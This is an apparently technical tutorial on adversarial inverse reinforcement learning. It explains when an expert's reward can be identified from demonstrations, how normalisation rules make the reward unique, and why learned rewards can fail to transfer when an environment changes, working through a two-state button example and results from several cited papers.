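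AIRL could use such data by sharing one g between two classifiers, each with its own h and learner. The user would have to know both discount factors and be confident that the experts have the same reward. The user can partly check the second condition, because the equations usually have no solution if the rewards differ. In the two-state example, the first expert presses "right" equally often in L and R, so the less patient expert must do the same if the two have the same reward. Rolland and colleagues note that the two "experts" could also be one person whose environment changes but whose reward doesn't, as often happens in economics.

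### What no number of experts can reveal

Some parts of the state, such as the weather or the stock market, change on their own. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes a variable that depends only on its own previous value, no number of experts can identify an unrestricted reward, even if the variable behaves differently in each expert's environment. Someone may enjoy sunny days, but this preference can't affect their choices if they can't influence the weather. The letter in the A and B example is such a variable, because an A always follows a B.

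Restricting the reward to a few known features can solve this problem. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies on its own. The model had 400 states, and the two-expert matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799, leaving 247 free directions besides the constant. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's output, remaining capital and investment, they recovered the weights exactly. The constant was no longer free either, because no combination of these features is constant.

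### Experts with a deadline

The effect of a known deadline on behaviour, described in the previous section, can replace a second expert. Kim and colleagues proved this in 2021 for deterministic environments and a reward that stays the same at every step. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions and to a known reward at the end.

Suppose the agent in the two-state example starts in L and presses only two buttons. The three rewards in the table above all lead it to press "right" first with probability 0.711. On the last press, that probability is 0.5, 0.711 or 0.027, depending on the reward. We can use the last press to compare the immediate rewards within each state, and the first to compare L with R.

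The deadline must be late enough for the agent to reach every state in enough different ways. For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues show that d + 1 steps are enough if the agent can reach every state within d steps and can stay in its starting state. If it can't stay there but can return in either R or R' steps, where R and R' have no common factor, d + RR' steps are enough. For example, suppose the agent starts at A, which leads to B or C, while B leads to A and C leads to B. It can reach every state within one step and return to A in 2 or 3 steps, so 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 steps are enough. In the environment with A1, A2, B1 and B2, every round trip takes an even number of steps, so no deadline is late enough to recover the full reward.

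This approach needs many recorded episodes because the observer has to estimate a separate policy for each number of steps remaining. In AIRL, the policy and h would need that number as an input, but g would not.

### Why a passing test can fail on real data

A rank test gives a yes-or-no answer, but in practice the policies and transitions have to be estimated. Cao and colleagues note that the equations must also be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data don't cause large errors in the solution.

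In the two-state example, v(R) − v(L) equals the difference between the two experts' log-odds, divided by γ₁ − γ₂. Suppose the true value of v(R) − v(L) is 1 and the observer records 10,000 presses by each expert. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the divisor is 0.4 and the standard error is about 0.08. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the divisor is 0.01 and the standard error is about 3.1. The rank test succeeds in both cases, but the second estimate is useless because its standard error is about three times the true value.

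The same thing happens with one expert and a state-only reward when the actions have little effect. If pressing "right" raised the chance of reaching R by only 1 percentage point, 10,000 presses would give a standard error of about 2.2.

Estimated transitions can also make an environment pass the test even though its reward can't be recovered. The weather doesn't depend on the agent's actions, but in a finite record it will differ slightly between actions by chance. These differences can raise the rank of the matrix to the required value.

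Rolland and colleagues therefore recommend checking the matrix's second-smallest singular value, σ, which is zero when the test fails and small when it barely succeeds. (The smallest is always zero, because of the constant.) Suppose each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, a measure of the largest error it can cause. With k actions, the true matrix is certain to pass if

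σ > ε √(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂).

In the two-state example, σ is 0.33 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, so an error ε of up to 0.18 is acceptable. For discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, σ is 0.0075 and ε must be below about 0.004. Since ε shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, reaching the smaller error would take roughly 2,000 times as much data.

### Agreeing on one reward by convention

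When the data can't identify the reward, a user can still make the reward unique by normalising it with a fixed rule, such as the anchor action described earlier. Outside information sometimes justifies the anchor, as in Kang's example of John Rust's study of bus-engine replacement, where the anchor action is to replace the engine and the model takes the cost of replacement as given.

The weighted averages that van der Laan and colleagues use in place of an anchor can also come from measurements. Suppose an observer of the two-state example could measure the average reward for random button presses, which is 0 in L and 1 in R. Only the true reward function fits both the expert's behavior and these averages, so the observer wouldn't need to know the reward for each button separately.

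Without outside information, the choice of rule is arbitrary. Among the rewards that fit, the least-squares rule of Belomestny and colleagues picks the one with the smallest average square, weighting each state-action pair by how often the expert visits it. In the two-state example, this gives rewards of −0.67 for "left" and −0.17 for "right" in L, and −0.22 for "left" and 0.27 for "right" in R. Pressing "right" in R gets the highest reward, even though the true reward doesn't depend on the button.

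More data brings the estimate closer to the reward that the rule picks. Belomestny and colleagues prove that the squared error shrinks in proportion to N^(−2β/(2β + d)), apart from logarithmic factors, where N is the number of recorded steps, d is the number of state variables and β measures how smoothly Q varies. With β = 1, halving the squared error takes about 4 times as much data for two state variables and 64 times as much for ten. They also prove that no method can converge faster in general, even if the shaping is known.

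van der Laan and colleagues provide confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the normalised reward, such as the value of a policy, while allowing flexible machine-learning estimates of the expert's policy and the transitions. The intervals describe the expert's own reward only if it obeys the chosen rule. Otherwise, a large dataset can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

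Applying the same normalisation rule to the rewards from two AIRL runs, with the same transitions, γ and λ, gives matching rewards if and only if the original rewards lead to the same soft-optimal policy. A match is therefore no evidence that either run found the expert's reward.

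## Using a learned reward in a changed environment

Two rewards that fit the same expert are interchangeable only while the environment stays the same. If the effects of the actions change, one reward may still lead to good behaviour while the other leads to behaviour worse than chance.

### Swapping the buttons

Suppose someone rewires the two-state example so that "left" leads to R and "right" leads to L. The true reward is still 1 in R and 0 in L. A soft-optimal agent with this reward still moves to R with probability 0.711, but now does so by pressing "left".

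The v = 0 reward, stored as one number per button, is still −0.341 for "right" and −1.241 for "left". These numbers are the same in both states, so an agent with this reward gains nothing by being in one state rather than the other. It still presses "right", which now leads to L, with probability 0.711. Starting in L, it collects an expected discounted true reward of 2.60. The agent with the true reward collects 6.40, and an agent that presses buttons at random collects 4.50.

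Other rewards that fit the original expert fail in different ways. The table includes the two AIRL runs from the section on initialisation, which started from different values of h and both fit the expert perfectly.

| Reward, stored by state and button | v(R) − v(L) | Probability of moving to R before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| v = 0 reward | 0 | 0.711 | 0.289 |
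| AIRL run with h starting at 0 and 0 | 0.35 | 0.711 | 0.433 |
| AIRL run with h starting at 0 and 5 | 1.43 | 0.711 | 0.843 |
| Reward built from v(L) = 0 and v(R) = 5 | 5 | 0.711 | over 0.999 |

After the swap, the log-odds of moving to R are 1.8 times the number in the second column, minus 0.9. The reward from one AIRL run now makes L the more likely move, while the reward from the other makes R more likely, although the original environment gave no way to distinguish the two.

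### Why the way shaping is stored matters

If the reward function takes the next state as an input, the agent receives γΦ for the state it actually reaches. The shaping terms then cancel along any path under any transition rule, so this kind of shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal in the new environment.

A reward stored by state and action contains γΦ(T(s,a)) instead, where T(s,a) is the next state under the old rule. Under a new rule T', the next step subtracts Φ for a different state. Each step therefore leaves an extra reward of

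γ[Φ(T(s,a)) − Φ(T'(s,a))].

For the v = 0 reward, Φ is 12.41 in L and 13.41 in R. After the swap, the extra reward is 0.9 for "right" and −0.9 for "left". This turns a true preference of 0.9 for "left" into a preference of 0.9 for "right".

Fu and colleagues give a similar example with three states, where an agent earns 1 each time it returns from A to the third state and loses 1 each time it returns from B. Shaping can move these rewards to the actions that lead to A and B. If those two actions then swap effects, the learned reward still favors the action that used to lead to A, which now takes the agent to B.

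"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also states a theorem that any reward disentangled under all transition rules must depend only on the state. This is too strong, because the reward r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on the next state and still gives the right policy under every transition rule. The proof misses this counterexample because it considers only shaping written as a function of the action.

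A user with a state-only g can therefore transfer either g or the whole score f, if the new agent uses the same discount factor and the program evaluates h at the state the agent actually reaches. A table of f by state and action would not transfer, because it is the logarithm of the old policy.

### The maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested transfer in two simulated tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and they moved the wall so that the route around it was on the right instead of the left. In the second, an ant had learned to run forwards, and they shrank and disabled its two front legs. They then trained a new policy on each learned reward in the altered environment. The table gives mean scores over five runs.

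| Method | Inputs to the reward | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | State | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, copied unchanged | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only AIRL reward worked almost as well as the true reward. The state-action reward encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked, and performed slightly worse than copying a policy. GAN-GCL failed with either kind of reward, so restricting the reward's inputs to the state was not enough by itself.

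The ant result is more mixed. With the state-only reward, the ant learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs, but it scored only 41 per cent of what it scored with the true reward. The low score could mean that the learned reward was inaccurate or just that it was harder to optimise.

The maze result also doesn't always repeat. In the earlier PointMaze experiment, new policies trained on a state-only AIRL reward did badly when the wall was moved. But they had also failed in the original maze, so the moved wall can't fully explain their poor performance.

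Luo and colleagues distinguish two reasons a learned reward can fail to transfer. The reward may contain shaping that depends on the old transitions, or the final classifier may no longer be able to evaluate an untrained policy correctly. Only the second problem should also disrupt retraining in the original environment, so a user can test for it there before attributing a failed transfer to the new environment.

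### Rewards that can depend on the next state

A reward network that takes the next state as an input can represent harmless shaping, but it can also make much more damaging errors. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward of the form r(s,a,s') can be almost unconstrained under new transitions. For any numbers assigned to the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward fits the original evidence exactly as well as the true reward does and has those numbers as its average rewards in the new environment. This holds for any evidence that could be computed from the action values, including the expert's complete policy.

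The proof relies on next-state redistribution, which does not constrain the rewards for impossible steps. Every step after the button swap was impossible before it, so its reward could be anything.

A partial change also leaves the reward undetermined. Suppose that pressing "right" used to reach R 80 per cent of the time and L otherwise, with an average reward of 1. Rewards of 8.33 for reaching R and −28.33 for reaching L would give the same average. If the button now reaches each state half the time, the average for those rewards becomes −10.

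The smaller the change in the environment, the more extreme the rewards must be to do the same damage. If the probability of reaching R fell only from 80 to 79 per cent, an average of −10 would require rewards of about 221 and −879. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the reward, so a user who knows that the true reward lies in a narrow range has more protection than the theorem suggests.

Redistribution is impossible if the reward doesn't take the next state as an input. A state-action reward can still include shaping in its values for each action, as the v = 0 reward does. A state-only reward avoids both problems if the expert's reward depends only on the state and the environment meets the recovery conditions described earlier.

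### Does soft actor-critic spoil the reward?

Zhang and colleagues claim that the entropy bonus in soft actor-critic (SAC) entangles the reward with the training environment, and that users should infer rewards with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead.

They tested this claim on five transfers, three between mazes and two between ants. They inferred rewards using either PPO or SAC, then trained new policies on those rewards, again using either algorithm, with five seeds. Inferring the reward with PPO and retraining with SAC worked well in all five transfers and came close to training on the true reward. Rewards inferred with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm they used for retraining.

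In four standard imitation tasks without transfer, however, AIRL learned faster and scored higher with SAC than with PPO. Imitation performance therefore did not predict which reward would transfer.

The theoretical explanation is less convincing than the experiments. In the theorem, the expert maximises reward alone, so its action values satisfy

Q(s,a) = r(s) + γE[Q(s',a')],

where the expert chooses a'. The SAC learner has an entropy bonus of weight α, so its action values satisfy

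Q'(s,a) = r'(s) + γE[Q'(s',a') − α log π(a'|s')].

The theorem assumes that the learner ends up with the expert's policy and that Q' = Q − Φ for some function Φ of the state. Substituting this into the second equation gives

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) + γαE[log π(a'|s')].

The last term is the supposed entanglement, but it normally disappears if the expert maximises reward alone. Such an expert normally takes one action in each state, and the logarithm of that action's probability is log 1 = 0. A learner with an entropy bonus takes every action sometimes, so no finite reward would make it exactly copy an expert that takes only one action in each state. The theorem's assumptions can all hold only if the expert is indifferent between all its actions and happens to randomise.

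If the expert has the same entropy bonus as the learner, the bonus appears in both equations and cancels. The original recovery proof by Fu and colleagues uses the soft equation for both rewards, although Zhang and colleagues describe the proof as using the ordinary equation.

PPO doesn't remove the bonus from AIRL either, because AIRL's training reward, f − log π, already includes a bonus of weight 1. SAC adds its own, which brings the total weight to 1 + α. If α is 1 and the expert in the two-state example has λ = 1, the total is twice what it should be. As an earlier section showed, g is then 1.31 higher in R than in L, while the true difference is 1. After the button swap, an agent with this g would move to R with probability 0.765 instead of 0.711. The error is modest, and in this case it doesn't reverse the preference. The user can avoid it by giving SAC the score f without the −log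 π term and setting α to 1.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to the same five tasks but blame the variance of SAC's training instead of its entropy bonus. SAC is off-policy, meaning it learns from steps that older policies took. Their analysis weights each step by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one, and the variance of this ratio grows as the policies diverge. However, SAC's standard update doesn't use this ratio. PPO does, because it updates the policy several times on each batch.

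They also argue that the environment is unlikely to be the cause, because a large random transition matrix P almost always satisfies rank(P − I) = n − 1. But this condition doesn't ensure that the reward can be recovered, as explained in the previous section.

The experiments give a reason to try PPO first when inferring a reward for similar tasks, but they don't isolate the cause, because SAC and PPO differ in how they reuse data as well as in their entropy bonuses. Running SAC with several bonus weights, and with f in place of f − log π, would test the entropy explanation.

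### How much a change can cost

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) bounds the loss from transferring a reward. Under each transition rule, the shaping terms form a space of changes to a state-action reward that don't affect behaviour. The more this space turns when the transitions change, the more the new policy can be affected by shaping that had no effect under the old ones. The paper measures the turn by the largest principal angle θ between the old and new spaces, which generalises the angle between two lines or planes.

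In the two-state example, reducing each button's reliability from 100 to 90 per cent turns the space by about 6 degrees. Swapping the buttons turns it by 84 degrees, close to the maximum of 90. An agent with the v = 0 reward loses 0.03 in value after the first change and 3.80 after the second, counting entropy bonuses.

For a reward learned from one expert, the loss in the new environment is at most

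(2/η) max(2ε/σ, D² sin² θ).

Here ε is how far the expert falls short of optimal under the learned reward, D is the largest distance between any two rewards that the user considers possible, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. More demonstrations can reduce ε, but they don't affect the term with θ.

With two experts, the bound covers every possible new transition rule:

loss ≤ ε/(ησ sin²(θ₂/2)).

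In this bound, θ₂ is the second principal angle between the two experts' environments. The first is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the optimal policy in either environment. The bound is useful only if the experts' environments differ enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which actions barely affect the next state in either environment. The data pass the rank test, yet both experts look almost optimal under the opposite of the true reward. In a third environment, where actions matter, a policy trained on this reversed reward loses about 4.81.

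The bounds are too loose to predict actual losses. With γ = 0.9, two actions, λ = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, two of the factors in the two-expert bound alone multiply to about 2 × 10¹². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and describe the worst case. The angles are more useful for ranking planned changes or choosing between possible second environments.

A grid-world experiment supports this use. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The researchers tested the learned reward in a south wind and in a windless grid where each action was remapped to the next direction, much like the button swap. When the wind was stronger, the experts' environments differed more and the learned reward transferred better to both tests.

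### Learning with the new environment in mind

If the user can choose where the expert gives its demonstrations, a few well-chosen environments can replace many repetitive ones. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose requesting each demonstration in the environment that would add the most information about the reward. They prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from features of the reward that matter in the new environment but that no available training environment reveals, so more demonstrations in those training environments can't reduce it.

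The experiments tested the method on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, using 100 demonstrations and ten training environments. These environments differed from one another either to a similar degree or unevenly. The table shows the worst loss across 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen actively | 2.86 | 12.63 |
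| Reward, environments used in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Actively choosing environments helped most when they differed unevenly. With only one training environment, the inferred reward transferred worse than a copied policy, which is consistent with the maze scores for state-action AIRL. The rewards in these tests could depend on the action as well as the state, so one environment was not enough to determine their shaping.

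In a separate test with 100 mazes, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. An expert that can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding. So far, tests of the method have covered only small environments and rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

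Sampling error can also carry over from one environment to the next. The usual approach estimates the reward first and then treats it as correct when computing a new policy, so a small error in solving the original environment's equations causes a proportional error in the new action values. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) instead solve the equations for both environments together, using recorded transitions from each. This cancels the effect to first order, although sampling errors in both sets of transitions still matter. Tests in a sepsis simulator supported the comparison.

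The joint approach doesn't identify which of the fitting rewards is the expert's. Hao and colleagues make the reward unique with the kind of normalisation described earlier. In the two-state example, using "left" as the anchor selects the button reward, which leads the agent to L after the swap. With a more accurate estimate of that reward, the agent would make this mistake more consistently.

### Explaining what an expert wants

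A user may also want the right reward to understand the expert, without planning to train another agent. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of how people choose routes and daily activities, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) stress that matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences. A reward that reproduces today's traffic may predict poorly how travelers would respond to a new toll or a closed road.

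Tran and colleagues also warn that a flexible reward can reflect factors unrelated to preferences, such as congestion, recording errors or unavailable options. For example, if a road was closed when the data were collected and the model doesn't include the closure, drivers will seem to dislike that road. Testing the model's predictions on new trips during the closure would not reveal the mistake. They therefore treat accuracy on held-out trips as evidence about prediction only. To test whether a method recovers preferences, they call for real interventions or data generated from known preferences.

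Even a reward that transfers perfectly can leave it unclear what the expert values. In the two-state example, a reward for being in R and a reward for arriving there differ only by shaping that leaves the optimal policy the same however the buttons are rewired. Rewiring them therefore can't show which of the two the expert enjoys. A user can still report comparisons that are the same under both rewards, such as the difference in value between two policies.
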